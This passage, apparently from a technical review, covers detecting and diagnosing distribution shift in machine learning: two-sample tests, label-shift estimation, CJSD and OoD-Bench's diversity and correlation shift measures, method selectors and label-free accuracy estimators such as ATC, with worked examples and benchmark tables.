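Many robustness methods suit one type of shift, so knowing which type to expect would at least shorten the list of candidates. How much someone can learn about the type depends on whether they have only training data, unlabelled inputs from the deployment as well, or deployment labels too.

### One training set, two futures

Suppose the model trained on 1,000 photographs of cows and camels gets a new user. The user might live in a country where the backgrounds are swapped, with cows on sand and camels on grass, or might be a publisher with line drawings of the same animals on white paper. The training images and the four counts (570, 30, 70 and 330) are compatible with either case.

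The two shifts favour different methods. After the swap, the background rule is always wrong, so undersampling by group would help. The drawings contain neither grass nor sand, so the main difficulty is recognizing an animal without fur or shading. In the large comparisons, pretraining and augmentation did best on attribute values missing from training, while rebalancing did not help. Undersampling may hurt on the drawings, because it leaves fewer photographs to learn shapes from.

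The 90% agreement between background and animal, which OOD-Chameleon's descriptor records, shows that a swap would be harmful, but not how likely one is.

Data from several domains help because they show what has varied before, which IRM uses. But if the data from every country are photographs, the differences between countries contain no information about drawings. Choosing a method based on those differences assumes that the next domain will differ from the training domains in the same ways they differ from each other. A handful of domains is weak evidence for this assumption. If cows mostly stand on grass in all of four randomly chosen countries, the opposite could still be true in up to about half of all countries, at 95% confidence.

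The next domain can also differ from the training domains in the same way they differ from each other, but by much more. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) builds such a case from NICO, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles in various surroundings. Animals appear in 10 of the 410 photographs taken on snow in one training domain and in 20 of 410 in the other, but in 90 of 100 in the test domain. Someone with only the training domains could learn that the link between snow and vehicles varies, but not that it can reverse.

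### Detecting a change in unlabelled inputs

With unlabelled deployment inputs, we can at least check whether P(X) has changed. A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. Such tests lose power on images, which have thousands of pixels, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, first reduced each image to a few numbers. They compared several ways of doing this, including principal components, random projections, autoencoders and the classifier's outputs.

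The classifier's outputs worked best overall for detecting shift. For a task with ten classes, the classifier gives each image ten predicted probabilities. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares each probability's values on the old and new data, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Because ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, the method reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/10 = 0.005.

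Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts on MNIST and CIFAR-10, such as adding noise, rotating images and removing images from one class. The method detected 47% of the shifts with 100 deployment images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. Testing the raw pixels detected 36%, 54% and 72% at the same sample sizes. Removing images from one class was among the harder shifts to detect, and the detection rate was 7% with 100 images and 40% with 1,000.

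*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced three of the original tests: KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections, and a test based on the MMD distance. The reproduced detection rates differed from the published ones by three to five percentage points on average. The table gives the tests' detection rates with 1,000 images.

| Shift | Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
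|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images and a missing class together | All three | 100% | About 60% |
| Missing class | MMD | 60% | 27% |
| Missing class | KS tests | At most 27% | At most 13% |

On CIFAR-10 images altered slightly to fool the classifier, both KS tests detected nothing and MMD detected 7%. Each figure for a missing class comes from only 15 comparisons, so 27% means four detections. The reproduction left out the classifier-output method, so it confirms that detection is generally difficult better than it confirms the original finding about which method was best.

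A detected shift may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on another range. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests even detected a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, where the sixes slant differently. To judge whether a shift is harmful, they train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then label the inputs it most confidently classifies as new. This still requires some labels, but far fewer than labelling the whole sample.

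### Estimating class frequencies without labels

Under label shift, unlabelled inputs can reveal more than the fact that something changed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate the new class frequencies from a classifier's predictions and its known error rates. Let C be the confusion matrix, where C_ij is the share of held-out training data that the classifier assigns to class i and that belongs to class j. Let μ_i be the share of deployment inputs that it assigns to class i. Then

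μ = C · w, so w = C⁻¹ · μ

where w_j is the new frequency of class j divided by its training frequency.

Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of cows and 80% of camels, and 60% of the training photographs show cows. In a new country, it labels 34% of photographs "cow". If q is the true share of cows there, 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) should equal 0.34, so q = 0.20. Dividing each animal's new share by its training share gives the weights for retraining the classifier or correcting its outputs, which are 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.33 for cows and 0.8/0.4 = 2 for camels.

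The method assumes that P(X|Y) stays the same, that the training data contains every class that occurs in use, and that C is invertible, meaning that the classifier can tell the classes apart. A better classifier gives a more precise estimate. Here, an error of one point in the share of "cow" predictions changes the estimate of q by 1.4 points. With a classifier that gets only 55% of each class right, the same error would change the estimate by 10 points. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a version that uses predicted probabilities instead of hard decisions, and a maximum-likelihood alternative.

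The first assumption is the most likely to fail unnoticed. If 60% of photographs still showed cows, but more of the cows stood on sand and the classifier recognized only 43% of them, it would also label 34% of photographs "cow". The formula would again give q = 0.20, and the correction would make the classifier even less likely to recognize a cow. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the task is impossible without assumptions about how the distribution changes.

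### Naming the shift without labels

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) combines both techniques to distinguish three types of shift in medical images: label shift (which the paper calls prevalence shift), covariate shift and a mixture of the two. If the tests detect a shift, the method estimates the new disease frequency and resamples the old images to match it. If the old and new images no longer differ, the method reports prevalence shift. If they still differ, there is covariate shift, and the method then compares the classifier's outputs to determine whether prevalence has changed too.

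The method needs two kinds of test because each misses some shifts. Tests on the classifier's outputs were better at detecting prevalence shifts, but they detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. A classifier can learn to find pneumonia without representing patients' sex. Tests on features from self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, detected 85% of those changes on average with 250 images.

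Roschewitz and colleagues tested the full method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. It correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. It identified 89% of changes in scanner or site with 500 images, and 85% of mixed shifts with 1,000.

These are good results for a method that uses no deployment labels, but it cannot identify concept shift. The researchers created the shifts by resampling labelled datasets, so each image kept its diagnosis. If a hospital changed its criteria for pneumonia, the method would still output one of its three types or no shift.

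### The same inputs with three different disease rates

No test on the inputs can distinguish between types of shift that produce the same input distribution. Suppose a model predicts a disease from age group alone. In training, 30% of patients are old, 20% of the old have the disease, and 5% of the young do, so the overall prevalence is 9.5%. After deployment, 60% of patients are old. The table gives the new prevalence under three explanations for this change, all with the same inputs.

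| What happened | New prevalence |
|---|---|
| P(Y\|X) stayed the same | 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14% |
| The rate among older patients fell to 10% | 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8% |
| P(X\|Y) stayed the same | 91% |

The last figure comes from the label-shift formula. In training, 63% of patients with the disease were old, compared with 27% of those without it, so under label shift a clinic where 60% of patients are old would have to consist almost entirely of people with the disease. A doctor would reject that explanation immediately, but would be relying on medical knowledge rather than the inputs.

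Inputs alone can sometimes rule out label shift. If 70% of the new patients were old, no mixture of the two training classes could explain it, because even among the sick patients in training, only 63% were old. But inputs alone can never show that P(Y|X) stayed the same. Collecting a larger sample or replacing age with X-rays would not help, because every distribution of inputs is compatible with many different rates of disease.

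The remedies differ too. The model's predicted risks remain correct if the rates within each age group still hold, but if the rate among the old has halved, its predictions for them are twice as high as they should be.

Resolving the question takes fairly few labels if someone knows which patients to check. If the training rate of 20% is well established, about 110 labelled older patients are enough to detect a fall to 10% with 80% probability, using a test at the 5% level. That means labelling about 180 patients chosen at random, or only the 110 if the clinic selects by age. However, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes labels as costly and time-consuming to obtain, and calls for models that could approximate them. Such models would need checking against real labels, since a change in P(Y|X) could make them wrong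 as well.

Pullu and colleagues' experiments show the same limit in practice. They used artificial data streams in which P(Y|X) changed while P(X) stayed the same. Tests on single input features detected none of the changes in four of the five families of streams. In the fifth, they detected an artefact of how the stream was generated. Random-projection and MMD tests that also included the label detected the changes in all five families.

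### Separating covariate shift from concept shift

With labeled data from both training and deployment, one can measure how much of a shift is in the inputs, P(X), and how much is in the relation between inputs and labels, P(Y|X). *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) does this with two classifiers that predict whether an example comes from the training or deployment data. The first uses only the input x, and the second uses both x and the label y. If adding y improves the prediction, P(Y|X) has changed.

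Let Z stand for the dataset that an example comes from, with both equally likely. Information theory splits the total difference exactly:

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The first term on the right measures covariate shift. Oda calls the second term the Conditional Jensen–Shannon Discrepancy (CJSD) and estimates it by subtracting the second classifier's average log-loss on held-out data from the first classifier's. Its maximum is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If each input has only one correct label and P(X) stays the same, CJSD divided by ln 2 is the share of inputs whose label has changed.

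In the patient example, the covariate term is 0.046 under both of the first two explanations. CJSD is zero if P(Y|X) did not change and about 0.004 if the disease rate among older patients halved. The second value is tiny, even though the change is medically important, because few patients have the disease in either period.

Oda compared ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets, some synthetic and some built from real data on electricity prices and forest cover. CJSD ranked every pair with concept shift above every pair with only covariate shift, for an AUC of 1.0. Measures that compare only inputs scored 0.0, and those based on training a model on one dataset and testing it on the other scored about 0.8. A nearest-neighbour estimate of the same quantity as CJSD also reached 1.0, but fell to 0.72 with 64-dimensional inputs. With 6,000 examples per dataset, CJSD stayed at 1.0 up to 256 dimensions,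 although it needed a stronger type of classifier at the top of that range.

The perfect score comes from shifts that Oda constructed, and smaller or messier ones are harder. On CIFAR-10H, which contains labels from many human annotators, CJSD detected the change when 10% of the labels were randomly corrupted. It did not detect differences between real groups of annotators, such as fast and slow ones, because these fell below a detection floor of 0.001. The patients' value of 0.004 is above that floor, but the floor depends on the data and the classifiers. In a case designed to mislead the method, where the first classifier was too simple for its task, CJSD was 0.024 when its true value was zero. A more flexible classifier removed the false signal.

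CJSD also becomes uninformative when the old and new inputs barely overlap. If the first classifier can always distinguish old inputs from new ones, adding the label can't improve the classification, so CJSD is zero no matter how much the labels have changed. This would happen with the drawings of cows and camels. Oda recommends deferring the decision in such cases instead of concluding that P(Y|X) is unchanged.

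Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that concept shift is not even well defined there, because the training distribution does not determine P(Y|X) for inputs that it never produces. They propose pairing training inputs with nearby deployment inputs, using optimal transport to keep the total distance small, and comparing the label distributions within each pair. Their measure S_concept forms part of an upper bound:

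deployment error ≤ training error + a · S_covariate + b · S_concept

The constants a and b depend on how sharply the model's outputs and the loss can change. On Colored MNIST, the estimated bound followed the test error closely during training. On PACS, the bound was much looser but moved in the same direction as the test error.

This measure is better for bounding errors than for diagnosing a shift. Because the share of older patients doubles, half of the older deployment patients must be paired with young training patients. These mixed pairs make up 30% of all pairs, and old–old pairs make up another 30%. If P(Y|X) is unchanged, the disease rates differ by 15 points in the mixed pairs and are equal in all other pairs. If the rate among older patients instead fell to 10%, the rates differ by 5 points in the mixed pairs and by 10 in the old–old pairs. Ignoring a small smoothing term, S_concept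 is 0.045 in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

### Diagnostic software

Practical tools differ in which of these quantities they measure. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) presents DetectShift, which tests for changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y), P(Y|X) and the joint distribution. It uses the same kind of statistic for each, so the user can compare the sizes of the changes.

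The Python library *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) is for health records collected over time or at several hospitals. One part compares the distributions of data from different months or hospitals and plots each batch as a point on a map, with similar batches close together. This needs no labels unless the user wants to compare patients with the same outcome. The other part, which does need labels, trains a model on each batch and tests it on the others to show where a model trained at one hospital would fail.

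The cause of such a failure can't be identified from the failure alone. Oda calculated a score of this kind for synthetic datasets with the same P(Y|X) but increasingly different inputs. The score rose from 0.001 to 0.346 because each model was making predictions far from its own training data. A hospital that relied on the score could therefore mistake a change in inputs for concept shift.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

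OoD-Bench connects the measurement of a shift to the performance of methods. Ye and colleagues divide a shift between two environments into two parts. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of them, such as drawings that appear only in deployment. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but have a different relation to the label. With p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution, the definitions are

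D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Here z ranges over features that do not determine the label. S contains those found in only one environment, and T contains those found in both. Each measure runs from 0 to 1.

In the cow and camel example, D_div is 1 and D_cor is 0 for a shift to drawings. For a complete swap of backgrounds, D_div is 0 and D_cor is about 0.9. The calculation for the swap gives cows and camels equal weight because the definitions assume no label shift.

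To estimate the two values, Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which environment an image and its label come from, so that it tends to learn features that differ between the environments. They then estimate how common each combination of features is in each environment. Combinations with almost zero density in one environment count towards diversity shift, and the rest count towards correlation shift. The table gives some of the results.

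| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| TerraIncognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Most datasets lie close to one axis, which supports the distinction, but the individual values are rough. The value for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum and has an error bar of 0.80. Changing the network gave values as high as 2.68 for one domain of PACS. The near-zero diversity shift for ImageNet-R is also surprising, since the dataset consists of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects that ImageNet shows mostly in photographs.

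Ye and colleagues then compared 16 algorithms on the first seven datasets in the table. A method gained a point for each dataset where it beat standard training by more than the standard error, and lost a point for each where it did worse by more than that.

| Method | Score on four diversity-shift datasets | Score on three correlation-shift datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
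| SagNet | +1 | −2 |
| Standard training | 0 | 0 |
| CORAL | 0 | −1 |
| IRM | −1 | 0 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 |
| DANN | −2 | −3 |

No method had a positive score on both kinds of shift. Ye and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why specialised methods seemed no better than standard training in DomainBed, where most datasets have diversity shift.

The scores don't show how large the differences are. MMD has one of the two highest scores under diversity shift, but its average accuracy there is 69.7%, below the 70.5% for standard training, because it did much worse on TerraIncognita. The positive scores of VREx and GroupDRO under correlation shift come entirely from Colored MNIST. Ye and colleagues also used different rules to select models, with test-domain validation for Colored MNIST and CelebA and training-domain validation for PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita.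 Some of the difference between the two rankings could therefore come from the selection rule.

OoD-Bench also requires labelled data from both environments. It can classify a benchmark or a shift that has already happened, but someone with only training data cannot calculate either number for the next deployment. At most, they can measure the shifts between their training domains and assume the next one will be similar.

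### Whether a diagnosis improves the choice

Ye and colleagues suggest using the estimated shift to choose an algorithm, and their published results allow a rough check. Suppose a user picks RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most, for diversity shift and VREx for correlation shift. RSC averages 71.1% on the four diversity-shift datasets, 0.6 points more than standard training. VREx beats standard training by 26 points on Colored MNIST. On CelebA and NICO, which consist of real photographs, VREx averages 79.4%, compared with 79.7% for standard training and 80.1% for RSC. Always choosing RSC would have worked slightly better on those two datasets than following the diagnosis, although differences this small are mostly noise.

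Results on ImageNet-V2 support the diagnosis somewhat more strongly. This newly collected test set looks almost the same as the original, but Ye and colleagues estimated a strong correlation shift between them. They tested three methods that had at least roughly matched standard training under diversity shift, and all three did worse than standard training here. RSC, for example, scored 28.3%, while standard training scored 32.4%. The diagnosis would have been a reason to avoid RSC, but it did not identify a method that beat standard training. VREx and GroupDRO were not tested because ImageNet has no standard division into several training domains.

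There is better evidence that a wrong diagnosis can do harm. In the experiments of Kaur and colleagues, swapping the roles of two attributes removed most of CACM's advantage, but the researchers knew the correct roles because they had built the shifts themselves. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for label shift can badly damage a model's calibration when the real cause is covariate shift. They measured how often their method identifies the right shift, but not whether acting on the result makes the classifier more accurate. Fernández-Narro and colleagues match common problems to possible solutions, but they likewise don't test those solutions against a fixed choice.

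A convincing test would diagnose each shift from the data a user would have, choose a method based on that diagnosis, and compare the result with using one good method for every shift. None of these studies does this. In the large comparisons, even oracle selection added only 0.6 to 2.4 points over the best single method, so an imperfect diagnosis might add very little on average.

The 110 deployment labels from older patients that would reveal a change in the disease rate could instead be used to measure each candidate model's accuracy on older patients, to within about nine percentage points. Cygert and colleagues found that 100 labels were usually enough to choose good settings for test-time adaptation, while CJSD's main experiments used thousands of examples. If the aim is only to pick among existing models, testing them directly is probably the better use of a few labels. Identifying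 the type of shift is more useful when none of the candidates works, because it can indicate whether to recalibrate the measurements, collect images of a new kind or relabel old data.

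## Do selection rules hold for shifts they were not built on?

A selector is a model whose training examples are past shifts, each paired with the candidate methods' scores on it. A new kind of shift is therefore out-of-distribution for the selector as well as for the model it is choosing a method for, so good results on familiar kinds of shift are weak evidence that the selector will choose well on a new kind.

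### Many tasks, few shifts

OOD-Chameleon's 720 CelebA tasks come from only four pairs of attributes. Tasks from the same pair share a label and a shortcut, so their results probably resemble each other. A formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. If N results fall into clusters of m, and results in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, their average is about as precise as the average of

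N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent results. With 720 tasks in clusters of 180 and a correlation of 0.5, that is 8. Drawing 7,200 tasks from the same four pairs would still give 8. Adding a fifth pair would help more.

Jiang and Teney also tested the selector on other datasets, where it kept a small lead. These tests used group imbalances too, so they did not cover a new kind of shift.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* measured what happens when the problems themselves are new. The setting is black-box optimization, where a program searches for the lowest value of a function that it can only evaluate point by point. The researchers trained predictors of how often one search algorithm beats another, using features computed from 500 sampled points. Their problems were variants of 24 standard functions, with 100 training variants of each. They scored the predictions with

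R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true win rate, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average win rate. A perfect predictor scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

On new variants of the same functions, R² was 0.85 for one pair of algorithms. When the researchers left out one function at a time and trained on 2,300 variants of the other 23, R² for the same algorithms and features fell to −0.86. It was negative in all 36 conditions, which combined three pairs of algorithms, two sets of features, three ways of computing them, and training with or without augmentation. The medians ranged from −0.94 to −0.16.

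A predictor that always gave the average of the 23 training functions could score as low as −0.09, because that average excludes the function under test. A score of −0.16 is therefore close to what an uninformative predictor would get, while −0.94 means that the predictor had learned something misleading.

Adding more variants of the training problems did not make up for a lack of variety among them. In another experiment, the researchers stretched the functions' values without changing their order, which makes no difference to algorithms that only compare values. Adding stretched copies of the training problems raised R² on stretched test problems from 0.24 to 0.58, while adding the same number of ordinary variants left R² at 0.27 or below. The uncertainty also depends on the number of functions. One predictor beat another by 0.22, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.34 if the 24 functions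 are treated as fixed, and −0.10 to 0.62 if they are treated as a sample from a larger population.

This evidence doesn't involve robustness methods, and an unfamiliar function may be a bigger change than an unfamiliar hospital. The leave-one-out test also scored predicted win rates rather than the resulting choices of algorithm, and a predictor with a poor R² can still choose correctly. Even so, the drop in R² from 0.85 to −0.86 is a good reason to distrust any selector that has been tested only on resampled versions of its training tasks.

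### A selector that transferred

*MetaOOD* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its selector covers 11 out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, programs that flag inputs unlike a model's training data. A language model turns short text descriptions of the datasets and detectors into vectors. A regression model trained on past results uses these vectors to predict each detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one. The user then takes the detector with the highest predicted AUROC.

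On 24 new pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, MetaOOD had the best average rank of 12 selection strategies. It also beat the strongest simple baseline, always using the detector with the best past average (p = 0.018). GPT-4o mini, using only the descriptions, consistently chose Openmax, the best detector overall, so its selection was effectively fixed.

The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the significance test treats the 24 pairs as separate cases even though they share just three familiar datasets. Qin and colleagues state that no dataset in a test pair occurred in training, but Textures and CIFAR-100 appear in both their training and test lists. Average ranks also don't show how much detection improved.

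The larger problem for robustness methods is that MetaOOD needs a description of the unfamiliar data, which someone choosing a training method before an unknown shift doesn't have. Detecting an unusual input is also a different task from classifying it correctly. Still, the result suggests that a map from datasets to good methods can work on new datasets, at least when they resemble the old ones. Qin and colleagues expect it to work less well when past datasets are few or dissimilar, and propose letting the selector return "I do not know".

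### Estimating accuracy without labels

Someone with unlabelled deployment inputs could train several models, estimate each one's accuracy on those inputs, and keep the one with the highest estimate. This doesn't require a collection of past shifts, but it still requires assumptions about the new one. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an arbitrary classifier's deployment accuracy is identifiable only if the training distribution, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine P(Y|X) in deployment.

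In the clinic whose share of older patients doubled, three explanations fitted the same inputs. A model that labels everyone healthy would be right for 86%, 92% or 9% of patients, depending on which explanation is true. Any estimator that uses only the training data and the new inputs must give the same accuracy estimate in all three cases, so it is wrong in at least two.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless proposed a simple estimator that often works, average thresholded confidence (ATC):

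1. Give each held-out training example a confidence score, such as the model's highest predicted probability.
2. Find the threshold t for which the share of examples scoring below t equals the model's error rate on them.
3. Report the share of deployment inputs scoring below t as the estimated error.

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on held-out photographs of cows and camels, and its confidence is below 0.70 on 10% of them. If its confidence is below 0.70 on 25% of the photographs from a new country, ATC estimates 75% accuracy there. The share of photographs below the threshold has to match the share the model gets wrong, but they need not be the same photographs.

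ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across the shifts that Garg and colleagues tested. Some earlier methods learn from past shifts by fitting a line that relates accuracy to the distance between two datasets. On one real shift, the line failed to predict accuracy because the relation between distance and accuracy depends on the kind of shift.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use several networks instead of one. Their method extends accuracy on the line, the straight-line relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. Locating that line normally takes deployment labels, but counting how often two networks give the same answer does not. The simple version works as follows:

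1. For each pair of networks, measure how often they agree on held-out training data and on the deployment inputs.
2. Put both rates on the probit scale and fit a line through the pairs, with slope a and intercept b.
3. Apply the same a and b to each network's in-distribution accuracy.

A refined version of the agreement-based method had errors of 0.3 to 3.9 points in estimated accuracy on the eight datasets where agreement followed a line. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam it was off by about five points, compared with twelve for ATC. The linear fit was also much weaker on these two datasets, with an R² of 0.23 on Camelyon17 and 0.42 on iWildCam, compared with at least 0.97 on the shifts with a strong line. Being able to use a low R² as a warning is an advantage over ATC, which has no such check. However, the match between the agreement and accuracy lines is an empirical regularity, and Baek and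 colleagues found it only in neural networks.

Both estimators can fail when networks share a shortcut. If several networks rely on the background to tell cows from camels, nearly all of their answers will be wrong in a country where cows stand on sand and camels on grass. The backgrounds are familiar, so confidence stays high and ATC still predicts about 90% accuracy. The networks also continue to agree with each other, so the agreement line may look normal.

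### Where the estimators fail

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten estimators on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Some estimators produce only a score rather than an accuracy, so the benchmark measures Spearman's rank correlation between the scores and the models' true accuracies. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The benchmark counts an estimator as effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeds 0.7.

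ATC was effective on 19 of the 29 datasets and agreement on 20. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | What changes | ATC | Agreement | Effective estimators, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Image corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Data collection | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| DomainNet | Image style | 0.84 | 0.43 | 2 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
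| TerraIncognita | Camera location | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Only waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Only women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The failures include both camera-trap datasets, the tissue images from new hospitals and all three datasets with a strong spurious correlation. A user would most want a warning in these cases. On Camelyon17 and CheXpert, a user who chose the network with the highest agreement-based estimate would tend to get one of the worse ones.

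The results only partly support the conclusion of Yu, Li and colleagues that current estimators handle synthetic corruptions well but not complex natural shifts. Nine estimators were effective on the natural background shifts in NICO++, but only four were on the most severe corruptions of ImageNet, and two on a smaller version of that benchmark. Pretraining also mattered. On PACS, ATC ranked models more accurately when they started from CLIP than from ordinary supervised pretraining, perhaps because the CLIP models were less overconfident.

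The three datasets with spurious correlations also have test sets that contain only the worst group and therefore only one class. This could explain the worst result in the benchmark, on Waterbirds, where an estimator called COT ranks the best models last, with a correlation of −0.96. COT predicts low accuracy when a model's predicted labels differ in frequency from the validation labels. A model that recognizes every bird in the Waterbirds test set predicts "waterbird" each time, while the validation set contains both classes, so COT gives that model a low estimate.

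Testing on a single class does not explain the failures of ATC and agreement as easily. Yu, Li and colleagues tested five estimators on one class of PACS at a time, without a strong spurious correlation, and ATC's correlations stayed between 0.74 and 0.88. They attribute the failures to spurious correlations, which seems right for ATC and agreement, but the five estimators did not include COT.

Newer estimators address parts of the problem. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust confidence separately for each class, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Over six tasks and 6,572 test settings, this reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification, but they mainly studied changes in how the images were acquired. *Bridging Domain Expertise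 and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a foundation model as a second source of evidence, since a model that is biased on the new data can't reliably judge its own accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most work in this area makes strong assumptions about the source of the shift, and studies population changes and data-quality problems that occur together.

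ODP-Bench does not test whether a performance predictor such as ATC can be used to choose between robustness methods, for example between CORAL and standard training. Most of its models come from standard training and differ in architecture, pretraining or random seed. It also covers models trained on PACS with four other methods, including CORAL and Mixup, but ranks the models of each method separately.

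### Measures available before deployment

Someone without any deployment inputs can still compare trained networks by properties measured on the training data, such as sharpness, which is how much a network's loss rises when its weights change slightly. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested about 40 such measures on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They varied settings such as the learning rate and optimizer, then tested the networks on corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C) and on sequences of small perturbations (CIFAR-10-P).

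For each of 26 sets of networks, a measure picked one. The target was a small gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images. Normalized regret is

(gap of the chosen network − smallest gap) / (largest gap − smallest gap)

If the gaps in a set run from 20 to 40 points and the chosen network has a gap of 24, its normalized regret is 0.2. The table shows averages over the measures in each family.

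| Family of measures | Normalized regret | Chosen network in the best 10% | Chosen network in the best 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients during optimization | 0.22 | 35% | 45% |
| Calibration and confidence | 0.22 | 32% | 47% |
| Information criteria | 0.24 | 28% | 42% |
| Training and validation accuracy and loss | 0.28 | 26% | 44% |
| Sharpness | 0.29 | 29% | 40% |
| Network size and simple output statistics | 0.33 | 22% | 35% |
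| Random choice | 0.39 | 11% | 20% |
| Weight norms and margins | 0.50 | 11% | 17% |

Most families of measures beat chance, but they pick a network outside the top 20% more than half the time. Some individual measures did better. One version of sharpness had a regret of 0.13, compared with 0.18 for plain validation accuracy. A measure of how strongly the loss changes with the input found a top-20% network 65% of the time, compared with 58% for validation accuracy. However, validation accuracy's uncertainty interval overlaps theirs, and picking the winning measure after seeing the results also makes it look better than it is.

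A network with 60% accuracy on training images and 55% on corrupted images has a smaller gap than one with 100% and 75%, even though it is less accurate on both. This probably matters little in the main analysis, because Nakai and colleagues kept only networks with an average training loss of at most 0.01. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so these networks get at most 1.4% of their training images wrong. They did not fix that cut-off in advance, and without it the regret of validation accuracy rises to 0.30 while that of the best sharpness measure falls to 0.07.

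The ranking of families also varied with the architecture. Calibration measures had a regret of 0.14 on one type of network and 0.35 on ResNets, where choosing at random had a regret of 0.36. Only six sets contained ResNets, so the evidence is weak, but the table may not hold for other networks.

Nakai and colleagues tested whether a selection rule carries over from one shift to another. They used labelled results on one kind of altered image to choose a measure, then applied that measure to the other kind.

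| How the measure was chosen | Regret on CIFAR-10-P | Regret on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| From results on the other shift | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| From results on clean images | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Random choice of network | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Learning from the other shift beat a random choice of network but did no better than learning from clean images. Both shifts were forms of Gaussian noise, which made this an easy version of the problem. With ten sets of networks, the differences between the first two rows could be due to chance.

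### What a decisive test would need

A convincing test of a selector would exclude whole kinds of shift from its training collection. If the selector will be tested on scanner changes, the collection should contain no scanner changes from any hospital. Someone other than the selector's designers should probably define the kinds, since a narrow definition makes the test easy.

The held-out cases should also be real deployments, with their usual mixture of changes in inputs, class frequencies and labelling. For each kind of shift k, the quantity of interest is

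score of the selector's choice on k − score of the best fixed method on k

where both the selector and the fixed method come from results that exclude k. Choosing the fixed method in hindsight would make it too strong, and comparing only with standard training or a random choice would make it too weak. The regret relative to oracle selection is worth reporting as well, because it shows how much room for improvement remains.

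Researchers should register the selector, the candidate methods, the tuning budget and the measure of success before anyone sees the deployment labels. A hospital that plans to replace its scanners next year could register these now, publish the selector's choice, train both the chosen method and the fixed alternative, and compare the two models once doctors have labelled the new scans.

Several studies have done parts of this:

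| Study | What was new in the test | Real shifts? | Result against a fixed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Teney | Datasets, but always with group imbalance | No, resampled | Slightly ahead |
| Bell and colleagues | Datasets | Some | Behind always resampling, on average |
| Qin and colleagues | Pairs of datasets | Real images in artificial pairings | Ahead, for choosing detectors |
| Nakai and colleagues | One form of noise instead of another | No | No better than a fixed measure |
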